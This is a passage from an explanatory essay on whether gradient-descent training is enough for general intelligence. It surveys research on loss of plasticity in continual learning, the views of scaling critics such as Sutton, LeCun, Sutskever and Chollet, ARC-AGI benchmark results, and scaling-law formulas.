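Much of Kumar and colleagues' evidence from language models concerns behaviour. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three out of three trials, but got the same sum wrong every time with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. It might have learned one general way to add, or enough separate ones to cover all the usual cases, and Kumar and colleagues say its answers alone aren't enough to tell which. This also makes the hypothesis hard to refute by testing behaviour.

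Evidence from inside models is mixed. Kumar and colleagues cite a transformer that predicted legal moves in the board game Othello using many narrow rules, and a Claude model that added 36 and 59 partly by rough estimation. Sheppard and colleagues cite regular geometric structures that language models use for counting, days of the week and colours. They suggest that models may represent common topics well and rare ones badly. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) describes a more direct measure of entanglement, which involves targeting the parameters behind one fact in one kind of task and checking how much the model's accuracy changes on other facts and tasks.

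Finding fracture in a language model still wouldn't show that removing it helps. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) argues that a network with a layer that represents each factor separately doesn't automatically generalize to new combinations of factors, because the rest of the network also has to keep them apart as it processes them.

Sheppard and colleagues leave language models to future work. Their current method relies on fixed-length sequences in which each position always has the same role, and the version that worked fastest needs a slot for every possible input, which is impossible for ordinary text. A useful next test would be to train two language models on the same data with the same computing budget, using an adapted regularizer for only one, and compare them on topics that rarely appear in the data.

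## Whether gradient-trained networks can keep learning

Kumar and colleagues worry that a network with fractured representations will be hard to build on. Experiments on continual learning test directly whether trained networks can keep learning, whatever their internal structure. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained networks on long series of tasks and found that the networks gradually stopped learning. They concluded that "sustained deep learning requires a random, non-gradient component", the most direct experimental claim that gradient descent isn't enough. Their coauthor Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning and a critic of language models.

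They call this decline "loss of plasticity." It differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network gets worse at old tasks as it learns new ones. Suppose a network is trained to tell cats from houses, and then stop signs from school buses. It has forgotten if it can no longer tell cats from houses, and it has lost plasticity if it learns the second task less well than a new network would.

### Networks that slowly stop learning

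Continual ImageNet is a series of tasks built from photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. In each task, the network learns to tell two kinds apart, which allows about half a million possible tasks. The network makes 250 passes through 1,200 training images and is tested on 200 others before moving on to the next pair. Ordinary networks classified up to 88% of the test images correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they scored close to or below a linear network, which can only add up weighted inputs.

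In another experiment, a network learned to recognise five classes of image from the CIFAR-100 collection, then ten, and so on up to 100, while still training on the old classes. Since more classes make the task harder, Dohare and colleagues compared the network with others trained from scratch on the same classes. Earlier learning improved accuracy at first, but after 40 classes it began to reduce it. With all 100 classes, the network was 5% less accurate than one trained from scratch.

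They also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk, using PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. The robot learned well before the first change and did worse and worse afterwards. Even with constant friction, its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. Researchers usually stop such experiments at around 3 million steps, which may be why few had noticed the collapse.

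During the decline, the networks' weights grew, the units in a layer became more alike, and some units died. A ReLU unit outputs zero whenever its weighted input is negative. If that happens for every example, the gradient for its incoming weights is also zero, so gradient descent can't revise them. When networks learned to read handwritten digits whose pixels were shuffled differently in each task, up to 25% of the units died over 800 tasks.

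### Continual backpropagation

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, resets a few little-used units during training:

1. Take an ordinary gradient step.
2. Update a usefulness score u for every hidden unit: u ← 0.99 × u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|, where h is the unit's output and the w are its outgoing weights. A unit with output 0.5 and outgoing weights 0.2 and −0.4 currently contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If its score was 0.1, it rises to 0.102.
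3. Exempt units that are too new to judge. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, a unit was exempt for its first 1,000 updates.
4. In each layer, multiply the number of remaining units by a replacement rate, such as 0.00001, and add the result to a running count. When the count passes 1, reset the unit with the lowest score and subtract 1 from the count.
5. Give the reset unit new random incoming weights and set its outgoing weights to zero, so that it has no effect on the output until gradient descent finds a use for it.

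In a layer of 512 units, this rate means replacing about one unit every 200 updates. That was enough to eliminate the loss of plasticity in the CIFAR-100 experiment, and the method also did best on Continual ImageNet. The simulated ant kept improving when the researchers combined the method with a small penalty on large weights.

The method is a form of variation and selection because it replaces the least useful units with random new ones. But gradient descent still does nearly all the learning, and Dohare and colleagues write that the problem is not intrinsic to deep learning. Their results support adding a small evolutionary element to gradient descent, not replacing it.

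### Is randomness necessary?

The same experiments suggest that the added element may not need to be random. Networks trained with L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights and adds no noise, kept improving on Continual ImageNet over at least 5,000 tasks. This conflicts with the claim in the paper's abstract that only methods that keep injecting diversity maintain plasticity indefinitely.

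L2 regularization worked less well in other experiments. On the shuffled digits, it slowed the decline, but units kept dying. The network that lost plasticity on CIFAR-100 was already using L2 regularization.

Shrink and Perturb, which Jordan Ash and Ryan Adams introduced in 2020, also shrinks the weights but adds a little random noise to all of them. Comparing it with L2 alone gives some idea of what the noise contributes. Shrink and Perturb almost eliminated the loss of learning ability on the shuffled digits, but did little better than L2 on the ant. Too much noise made the loss worse, as did dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off units during training.

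Prakash, He and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, explain the loss by the shape of the loss function. They start with a simplified network, in which the error on a new task splits into separate components. After K training steps, gradient descent has multiplied each component by

(1 − ηλ)^K

where η is the step size and λ is the curvature of the loss in the corresponding direction. With η = 0.1 and λ = 1, a hundred steps reduce the component to about 0.003% of its original size. With λ = 0.001, 99% of it remains. A network can therefore have plenty of error left to correct and still make almost no progress, if most of that error lies in flat directions.

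They found this pattern in real networks too. On Continual ImageNet, an ordinary network still had many usefully curved directions at the start of task 50, but most had gone flat by task 300. They call this spectral collapse because it shows up in the spectrum of curvatures.

To prevent this, the L2-ER method adds two terms to the training loss. One is the L2 penalty, and the other rewards a high effective rank, which measures how many directions a layer's activity effectively uses. Two equally strong directions give an effective rank of 2, but if one accounts for 99% of the total strength, the effective rank is only 1.06. L2-ER uses no added noise or resets. The table compares its results with the earlier ones.

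| Did the network keep its plasticity? | Shuffled digits | Continual ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2, Dohare and colleagues | Partly | Yes | No | Mostly |
| L2, Prakash and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Continual backpropagation, Dohare and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with L2 |
| Continual backpropagation, Prakash and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| L2-ER, Prakash and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

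The two groups disagree about L2 on Continual ImageNet and about both older methods on CIFAR-100, so success seems to depend on details of the set-up. Prakash and colleagues averaged over only five or ten runs, compared with 30 for the image tasks in the earlier study. Even so, L2-ER is strong evidence that networks can keep learning without injected randomness, at least over the number of tasks tested. The method is ordinary gradient descent on a modified loss. The starting weights and the order of the data are still random, but this is also true of standard training.

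A reset can also be non-random. *FIRE* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) replaces each weight matrix, whenever new data arrive, with the nearest one that stretches all directions equally. If a layer amplified one pattern tenfold and shrank another to a tenth, it now passes on both at equal strength. This method doesn't use gradients either, and it beat standard resets on image tasks, a small language model and reinforcement learning. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) reports that encouraging a similar property during training also maintains plasticity on image tasks.

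The benchmarks may exaggerate the problem, because their tasks change so suddenly. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, trained a network to memorize random labels for digits. When the labels changed abruptly, its accuracy fell from 100% to chance within 50 tasks. When each set of labels blended into the next in steps of 2%, accuracy stayed almost perfect for most of the run. But gradual change may not always prevent the problem. Dohare and colleagues found that a tiny network lost plasticity even when its inputs changed slowly.

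### Eight languages and a Vietnamese test

Most of this evidence comes from small networks that classify images. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) studied transformer language models with 5 to 314 million parameters, not counting the tables that convert text into numbers. Each model trained on 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English, then on the same amount of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian. It then repeated the cycle with a fresh sample of text.

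After each cycle, the researchers copied the model and trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese. They recorded how quickly its loss fell and then deleted the copy, so Vietnamese stayed new to the main model. In most models, training on other languages at first made Vietnamese easier to learn. In every model, Vietnamese eventually became harder to learn, generally later in larger models.

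| Parameters (millions) | Tasks before the trend reversed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 6 |
| 12 | 6 |
| 27 | 16 |
| 39 | 18 |
| 53 | 54 |
| 83 | 54 |
| 106 | 62 |
| 314 | 118 |

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a scaling law to these figures:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

The reversal comes after T tasks of 5 billion tokens each, where T is proportional to P^0.8269 and P is the number of parameters. A model with one billion parameters reaches it after about 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, and a model with seven billion reaches it after about 1,800 tasks, or 9 trillion tokens. Seven times as many parameters therefore delay the reversal only about fivefold. The researchers conclude that scale can postpone the loss but can't prevent it.

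The three smallest models also lost plasticity when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so switching between languages wasn't the only cause. The 27-million-parameter model lost plasticity more slowly, however.

What was happening inside the models is less clear. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units in one layer became nearly inactive. The 12-million-parameter model lost more plasticity, but its share of inactive units didn't keep rising as it got worse. Resetting inactive units, as continual backpropagation does, might therefore not be enough for language models, though Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues didn't test it.

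### Small effects and long extrapolations

The measured effects are small. Before the reversal, training on other languages improved the Vietnamese score by about 0.5% in the 53-million-parameter model and by a little over 1.5% in the largest one. In the smallest models, the score varied by about 2% depending on which single language they were trained on beforehand. To reduce this noise, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues located each reversal using only tests that followed training on Chinese, German or Russian, and smoothed the results.

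After the reversal, learning Vietnamese gets harder, but it can remain easier than it was at the start for a long time. For the 27-million-parameter model, the trend reversed after 80 billion tokens, but the model didn't learn Vietnamese more slowly than it had after the first cycle until about 320 billion tokens.

The scaling law was fitted to eight models, and a seven-billion-parameter model is 22 times as large as the biggest of them. For the biggest, the formula predicts a reversal after 138 tasks, but it came after 118. The exponent has a standard error of 0.10, so the data don't clearly rule out an exponent of 1, which would mean that the delay grows in proportion to size. A straight line fits the eight points almost as well, though it was worse at predicting models left out of the fit. It gives nearly the same answer as the scaling law for one billion parameters (1.9 trillion tokens),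 but a different one for seven billion (12.6 trillion tokens).

If the formula holds, few developers who follow the classic recipe of about 20 tokens per parameter would run into the problem in a single training run. A one-billion-parameter model would reach the reversal at 1,800 tokens per parameter. But developers often train small models on far more tokens than the recipe suggests. Meta trained Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion tokens, which is past the formula's reversal point for a model of that size.

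Other work on long training loosely fits the formula. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer, Goyal and colleagues took versions of the one-billion-parameter model OLMo-1B from different points in pretraining and trained them to follow instructions. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Models with seven billion parameters showed no such effect up to 3 trillion tokens, which is well short of the 9 trillion in the formula.

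These may be different phenomena, though. Springer and colleagues found that longer pretraining makes a model's weights more sensitive to change, so fine-tuning damages abilities the model already has. This is closer to forgetting than to loss of plasticity. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) traces the sensitivity to the common practice of reducing the step size during pretraining. That practice can't explain the Vietnamese results, because Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues held the step size constant after a short warm-up in each task.

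Stronger weight decay during pretraining, a simple change, might also move the reversal. Developers often set its strength to 0.1, as Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues did. Han, Bordt and colleagues pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different strengths and then fine-tuned them (*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, 2026). On reasoning tasks, a strength of 1.0 gave the best results after ordinary amounts of pretraining, and 0.3 did after a run seven times as long. Some models that predicted text worse after pretraining performed better after fine-tuning. Stronger weight decay adds no randomness, but its effect over hundreds of successive tasks is unknown.

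### Ways around the problem

Developers can avoid loss of plasticity by periodically training a new network on the old and new data together, which Dohare and colleagues describe as the most common approach. But starting over takes more training. On the 5,000th task of Continual ImageNet, a completely reset network needed about 125 passes through the data to reach its best accuracy, while continual backpropagation reached almost the same accuracy in ten. For a large language model, each retraining can cost millions of dollars.

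Periodic retraining from scratch also draws new random weights, which could count as the random, non-gradient component. But every ordinary network starts from random weights, so if that satisfies the requirement, today's AI systems already meet it.

Another option, which takes less compute, is to save a version of the model from before the decline and train a separate copy of it for each new purpose, much as in the Vietnamese test. No copy then goes through a long series of tasks, but the copies don't share what they learn.

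A system can also take in new information without changing its weights, by reading it in the prompt or storing it in an external memory. Neither method reduces the network's plasticity. AlphaEvolve keeps its language model fixed and stores programs in a separate database, so some kinds of discovery do not require continual weight updates.

This approach is limited because a fixed model can use new information only in ways its training already allows. Extra memory, for instance, didn't stop the AI agents on Picbreeder from repeating themselves. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues hope that continual learning will let coding agents adapt to an unfamiliar codebase without relying entirely on long prompts. A useful test would be to give one copy of a model a year's worth of new material as searchable notes, train another copy on the same material, and compare them on problems that require that material.

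Retraining is hardest for a system, such as a robot, that learns from a live stream of experience and stores little of it. Resetting the whole network erases almost everything the system has learned and leaves little old data to relearn it from. Dohare and colleagues' argument for partial resets is strongest for such systems, although L2-ER also kept the simulated ant learning without resets.

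## Critics of scaling and what they would put in its place

Someone can doubt that larger language models will become generally intelligent without doubting gradient descent. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence, but they could still expect gradient descent to train whatever comes next. Richard Sutton and Yann LeCun, two of the best-known critics, would keep using it, and Ilya Sutskever hasn't called for abandoning it. François Chollet would move further away from it.

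### Sutton and the bitter lesson

Sutton, a coauthor of the plasticity experiments, also objects to what language models learn from. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that language models imitate people and have no goal in the world, so they get no feedback on whether an action was right. For example, a model trained on chess commentary learns which move a commentator would recommend, but it doesn't get the feedback that a program gets from playing the move and winning or losing the game.

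Advocates of scaling often quote Sutton's own 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson", which concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods with more computing power usually beat programs built around human knowledge. In chess, for instance, programs that relied on massive search defeated those that tried to encode how experts think. The essay names search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computation. In the interview, Sutton described language models as a way of building a great deal of human knowledge into AI, and for that reason he expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them.

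The complaint about missing feedback is strongest against models that only predict text. Developers now also reward models for correct answers and working code. But that learning normally stops when the model is released, and Sutton thinks it should never stop. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* introduces a podcast with Sutton and Khurram Javed, who founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously. They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations of the world. Sutton now says language models are roughly a quarter of intelligence, which sounds milder than his 2025 interview, but he still objects that they stop learning.

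Sutton's remedy, continual backpropagation, still learns mostly by gradient descent and only adds occasional random resets. According to Sequoia Capital, Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind this method. That claim goes beyond the experiments in the previous section, which mainly measured plasticity.

### LeCun's world models

LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks for images, wants to change what models are trained to predict. A model that predicts video pixel by pixel has to predict the position of every leaf on a tree, which is nearly impossible and rarely useful. LeCun's joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) instead predicts a summary, which can leave out details such as the leaves. One network turns the visible part of a scene into a list of numbers, a second does the same for a hidden or future part, and a third predicts the second list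 from the first. If the predicted list is (0.8, 0.1) and the actual list is (1.0, 0.1), the squared error is 0.04. Training could reduce this error to zero by making every scene produce the same list, so it needs a safeguard that keeps the lists informative.

In 2025, LeCun and colleagues at Meta presented V-JEPA 2, a model trained by gradient descent on over a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could guide robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data. To choose a movement, the program sampled many random action sequences, used the model to predict their outcomes, kept the best ones, and sampled again around them. This process uses variation and selection to choose the robot's next actions, but it does not change the network's parameters.

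LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that develops world models. His position has hardly changed since 2022, when he proposed a design in which an agent could even plan by following gradients through its world model.

### Sutskever's change of mind

Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, was one of the strongest advocates of scaling. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he said that the age of scaling was giving way to an age of research, because models generalize much worse than people. He compared a model to a student who has practised for programming contests for 10,000 hours, and said that another student who does well after 100 hours will probably have the better career.

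Evolution may have given people a head start in seeing and moving, since their ancestors did both for hundreds of millions of years. Sutskever doubted that this head start explains how quickly people learn mathematics or programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone. If he is right, people have a better way of learning than current models do. Evolution presumably produced it, but engineers would not need to repeat evolution to copy it.

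Sutskever said he had ideas about the missing principle but declined to describe them. The interview also covered value functions, which give a learner an estimate of how well an attempt is going before it ends. Engineers usually train these by gradient descent too. Sutskever added shortly afterwards that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing.

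### Chollet on curves and new situations

Chollet's argument bears more directly on gradient descent. In the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet describes a trained network as a curve fitted to data. Such a curve is useful between the known points but unreliable far from them. In a language model, the points on the curve include millions of small text-processing routines, such as rewriting an answer in the style of a pirate. The model responds to a prompt by retrieving some of these routines and blending them. Chollet argues that because the parameters stay fixed after training, the network can't on its own put together a new routine for a situation unlike any in its data.

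Chollet argues that intelligence requires the ability to extract reusable abstractions from experience and the ability to recombine them on the spot to fit a new problem. He grants that gradient descent does a decent job of the first, though it needs many orders of magnitude more data than people do. He says ordinary trained networks completely lack the second.

One of Chollet's examples is addition. A transformer trained on hundreds of thousands of sums gets most new ones right but keeps making mistakes, because it estimates from similar sums instead of carrying digits. Gradient descent doesn't always lead to this failure, though, because Sheppard and colleagues' small transformer learned to solve new division problems.

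Chollet's better evidence comes from ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles he released in 2019. Between 2019 and 2025, language models grew about 50,000-fold, but without extra reasoning at test time their scores rose only from 0% to around 10%. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76% at about $200 per puzzle and 88% at over $20,000 per puzzle. Chollet thought o3 showed the first signs of genuine fluid intelligence in an AI model.

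That concession narrowed the argument to one against pretraining on its own. A year later, Chollet (2025), in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, still held that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization". Chollet attributes o3's success to test-time adaptation, in which the system searches or learns while working on the problem. But gradient descent trained o3 to reason in this way, and one form of test-time adaptation is itself gradient descent on the puzzle's examples.

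Chollet favors program synthesis, an automatic search for a program that fits the examples. The Decoder describes a hybrid in which deep learning extracts abstractions, stores them in a growing library and suggests promising candidates, while a symbolic search assembles them into a program. Chollet founded the company Ndea to pursue this approach. An automated Summify summary of a March 2026 interview describes a more radical aim of replacing fitted curves with the shortest symbolic models that explain the data, and gradient descent with a new method called "symbolic descent".

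### Why a program gives no slope to follow

Suppose a puzzle shows rows of coloured cells, written as numbers, and the rule is to reverse each row, so that 3, 0, 5 becomes 5, 0, 3. In the programming language Python, `row[::-1]` does this. Changing one symbol breaks it:

| Program | Result for 3, 0, 5 |
|---|---|
| `row[::-1]` | 5, 0, 3 (correct) |
| `row[::+1]` | 3, 0, 5 (unchanged) |
| `row[::-2]` | 5, 3 (a cell is missing) |
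| `row[::-0]` | The program stops with an error |

Gradient descent relies on how the error responds to a very small change, and there are no intermediate symbols between minus and plus. Each of the three broken programs is one symbol away from the right answer, but a test that only checks for the correct row gives them the same score as random typing.

A program search can estimate a slope by averaging over samples, as evolution strategies do. It can give every symbol a probability and make the symbols in successful programs more likely. But with 40 possible characters, there are about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ strings as long as `row[::-1]`, and hardly any of them reverse a row. Nearly every sample scores zero, so the estimated slope is almost always zero too.

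A search for programs needs some way to narrow the options. The team that won the first ARC contest in 2020 tried combinations of hand-written building blocks by brute force and solved about 20% of the puzzles. A language model can also narrow the search, because gradient descent has taught it what useful code looks like. Its first hundred guesses may include a program that works, and a computer can run each one and reject the failures. The main reply to Chollet is that a network that can't contain every program may still be able to write the one it needs.

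### Three generations of puzzles

Each task in ARC-AGI-1 gives a few pairs of coloured grids that follow one hidden rule, and the solver must apply it to a new grid. The rules rely on basic ideas such as objects and symmetry, so knowing many facts doesn't help. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format, but its tasks combine several steps or rules. People take about 300 seconds per task on average, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1.

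ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets a few keys and sometimes a way to select a cell, but no instructions or stated goal. The score compares the player's number of actions with a human baseline. To keep the games distinct, the designers check whether one program could solve two of them with less than half the code of two separate solutions. *ARC-AGI-3* reported that the best AI systems scored below 1% at launch.

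The best scores listed in ARC Prize's *Results* rose quickly after that.

| Model (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6, September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2, November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

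ARC-AGI-3 scores depend heavily on the software around the model. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. An alternative set-up also preserves its reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar jump for GPT-5.6. In the standard set-up, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra gets 70.3%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Much of the remaining difficulty in the standard set-up is therefore in remembering earlier reasoning.

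### How the leading entries work

ARC Prize also runs contests in which systems have to work offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the team NVARC won the 2025 contest on ARC-AGI-2 by solving 24% of the private tasks, at 20 cents per task. NVARC trained a model with 4 billion parameters on synthetic puzzles and then trained it further at test time. Faisal reports that by December 2026, Yi-Chia Chen had reached 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 and Tufa Labs had won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%.

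*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another high-ranking entry, which uses an open language model. For ARC-AGI-2, several agents separately write and test programs that turn the example inputs into the outputs, and another agent inspects and revises their solutions. For ARC-AGI-3, an agent tries a few actions at a time and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. The model's weights are not trained on the test games. The system scored 87.2% and 75.6% on the contests' public leaderboards.

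These entries search over programs, as Chollet recommended, but a gradient-trained network proposes the programs. Some earlier entries added explicit evolution. In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, Berman recalls scoring 53.6% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024 with a language model that evolved Python functions. Berman chose functions because a computer can run and check them, according to *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*. In 2025, Berman replaced the Python with plain English instructions and scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2. This shows that the candidates need not be formal programs, but it doesn't prove that English works better, because the language models had also improved.

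*Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) tested how much an explicit program helps in ARC-AGI-3. Its agents could write a Python simulation of a game, check it against past moves and use it to plan. With Claude Opus 4.8, agents that chose when to request a simulation scored 88.5. When the software repaired the simulation after every failed check, the simulations were much more accurate but the score was lower, at 83.1. An accurate simulation may still fail to capture the goal of the game.

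In a later test with four newer models, every arrangement averaged at least 98.7, including direct reasoning without a simulation. The GPT-6.2 models still took fewer actions with simulations. One of these models got a perfect score for about $31 of computing. Less than four months earlier, Claude Opus 5 had needed $2,986. These results are from the 25 public games, which developers could have used in training, so they are weaker evidence of how models handle novelty than scores on hidden games.

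Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* gives the clearest picture of what search can do alone, because its system has no neural network. The system evolved short programs with the help of hand-written pattern detectors, and solved 13.3% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. Combined with NVARC's network, it scored 31.5% on the contest leaderboard. Non-gradient search was therefore very cheap and apparently complemented the network, though it was far behind the best systems. Case and Danger don't recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

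### Where Chollet's objection stands

The results support Chollet's view that a system has to do new work when it meets a new problem, but not the idea that this work must happen outside a gradient-trained network. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models and developed its own shorthand for tracking and planning. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. If symbolic reasoning is necessary, gradient descent can produce a network that does it.

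Chollet reasonably replies that, for the first two benchmarks, a developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions and train on the reasoning, which leaves little that is new in the test. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Gemini 3 used ARC's number code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt never mentioned the code or the benchmark. This suggests that such data was in its training. Practice on home-made games might also help with ARC-AGI-3, but the hidden games are harder to anticipate.

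The other reply is that ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency only within the game. It counts the actions a model takes but not the practice it had in training, which Chollet's own definition of intelligence takes into account. A model that must train on a large part of the internet before it can learn a game quickly may score well on the benchmark and poorly by that definition. Sutskever also complains that models need too much data, and the 2026 scores don't measure that.

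Small models trained from scratch on puzzles are a better test. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer for an hour and a half on about a thousand puzzles, with the test answers hidden. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles, but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal mentions a 76-million-parameter model, also trained from scratch, that has since reached 35.7% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. Gradient descent can evidently learn something from little data when the data suit the task. "Symbolic descent" has no comparable public result. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether systems can invent new ideas, which would be a harder test of Chollet's claim about recombination.

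### Who wants to replace gradient descent?

| Critic | Proposed remedy | Does it use gradients? | Does the critic say a non-gradient process is needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton | Agents that never stop learning from experience | Yes, with occasional random resets | Yes, as a small addition |
| LeCun | World models that predict abstract representations | Yes | No |
| Sutskever | An undisclosed principle for better generalization | Unknown | No |
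| Chollet, hybrid version | Program search guided by a network | Yes, to train the network | Yes, for the search |
| Chollet, "symbolic descent" | Short symbolic models in place of networks | No | Yes, for efficient learning |

L2-ER succeeds without adding randomness, which suggests that even the small amount Sutton adds may be unnecessary. LeCun wants a different objective and architecture, and more data from the physical world. Sutskever has identified a weakness but has not published a solution.

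Of these critics, only Chollet wants to rely heavily on a non-gradient method. He accepts that brute force could solve the puzzles in principle, but thinks it would take too many resources in practice. His proposed search has a fixed goal, which is to find a program that fits the examples. It could use evolution but doesn't have to, and it runs on ordinary computers without thermodynamic hardware or a living body.

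## What scaling laws and capability gains show

Whether scaled gradient descent is enough in practice depends on how models improve with scale. Scaling laws relate scale to loss, while tests and solved problems measure what trained models can do. A low loss doesn't translate directly into ability, and both depend on more than gradient descent.

### Ten times the parameters

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's loss falls smoothly as developers add parameters, data and computing power. They advised putting most of any extra computing power into larger models. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and concluded that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. Their formula is known by the name of their test model, Chinchilla:

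L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) showed in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the published constants fit the data badly, because the original fitting program had stopped too early and rounding added a further error. They read 240 of the results off a published chart and fitted the formula again:

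L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2,085.43/D^0.3658

For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, this gives a loss of 1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356 = 2.530. With 10 billion parameters and the same data, the middle term drops to 0.160 and the loss to 2.333. Another tenfold increase in parameters would lower the loss by only another 0.088. With 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, the loss is 2.131.

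The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2.530 corresponds to a typical probability of 8.0%, 2.333 to 9.7%, and 2.131 to 11.9%.

By this formula, halving the part of the loss above E takes about 7.3 times the parameters and 6.7 times the data. Training compute grows with the product of the two, so each halving multiplies the compute needed by about 49. Scaling therefore keeps reducing loss over the range the formula covers, but the compute needed rises steeply and the supply of text is limited.

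Predictions far outside the fitted range also depend on the choice of formula. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla form with a new one. The two made similar errors on the most distant predictions when fitted to a full grid of training runs, but with a sparser set of runs, the Chinchilla form's error was about six times the new form's. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) treats such cases as examples of the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's name for different models that fit the same data about equally well. The plasticity law in an earlier section has the same weakness because it is based on only eight models.

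### Why a lower loss is not the same as intelligence

The loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens take little reasoning to predict. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on several steps of reasoning, and a model raises its probability for those tokens from 1% to 90%. The average loss falls by ln(90)/1,000, or 0.0045, which is too small to notice on most charts. A model could also lower its loss by the same amount by learning which surnames are common in which countries. So the loss curve can stay smooth whether or not the model gains an important ability.

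E limits how well anything can predict a given body of text. It doesn't measure how intelligent the predictor is or limit what gradient descent can achieve. Part of any text is unpredictable for every reader. Nobody can know which name will follow "the stranger introduced himself as", so even a perfect reasoner would have a loss well above zero. A different collection of text, such as computer code, would have a different E.

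The value of E is also uncertain. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it at 1.69, and Besiroglu and colleagues got 1.82 in their refit. All the losses on the chart used for the refit were between 2 and 5, so both estimates are extrapolations.

### Scaling reinforcement learning and reasoning time

The Chinchilla formula doesn't cover the reinforcement learning that now follows pretraining. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for a formula that does. They found that a model's score follows an S-shaped curve:

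R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the score before this training, A is the ceiling, C is the compute spent, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60% and B = 1, it reaches 40% when C equals M, 56% at ten times that amount, and 59.6% at a hundred times. The formula predicted the outcome of a 100,000 GPU-hour run from its early stages.

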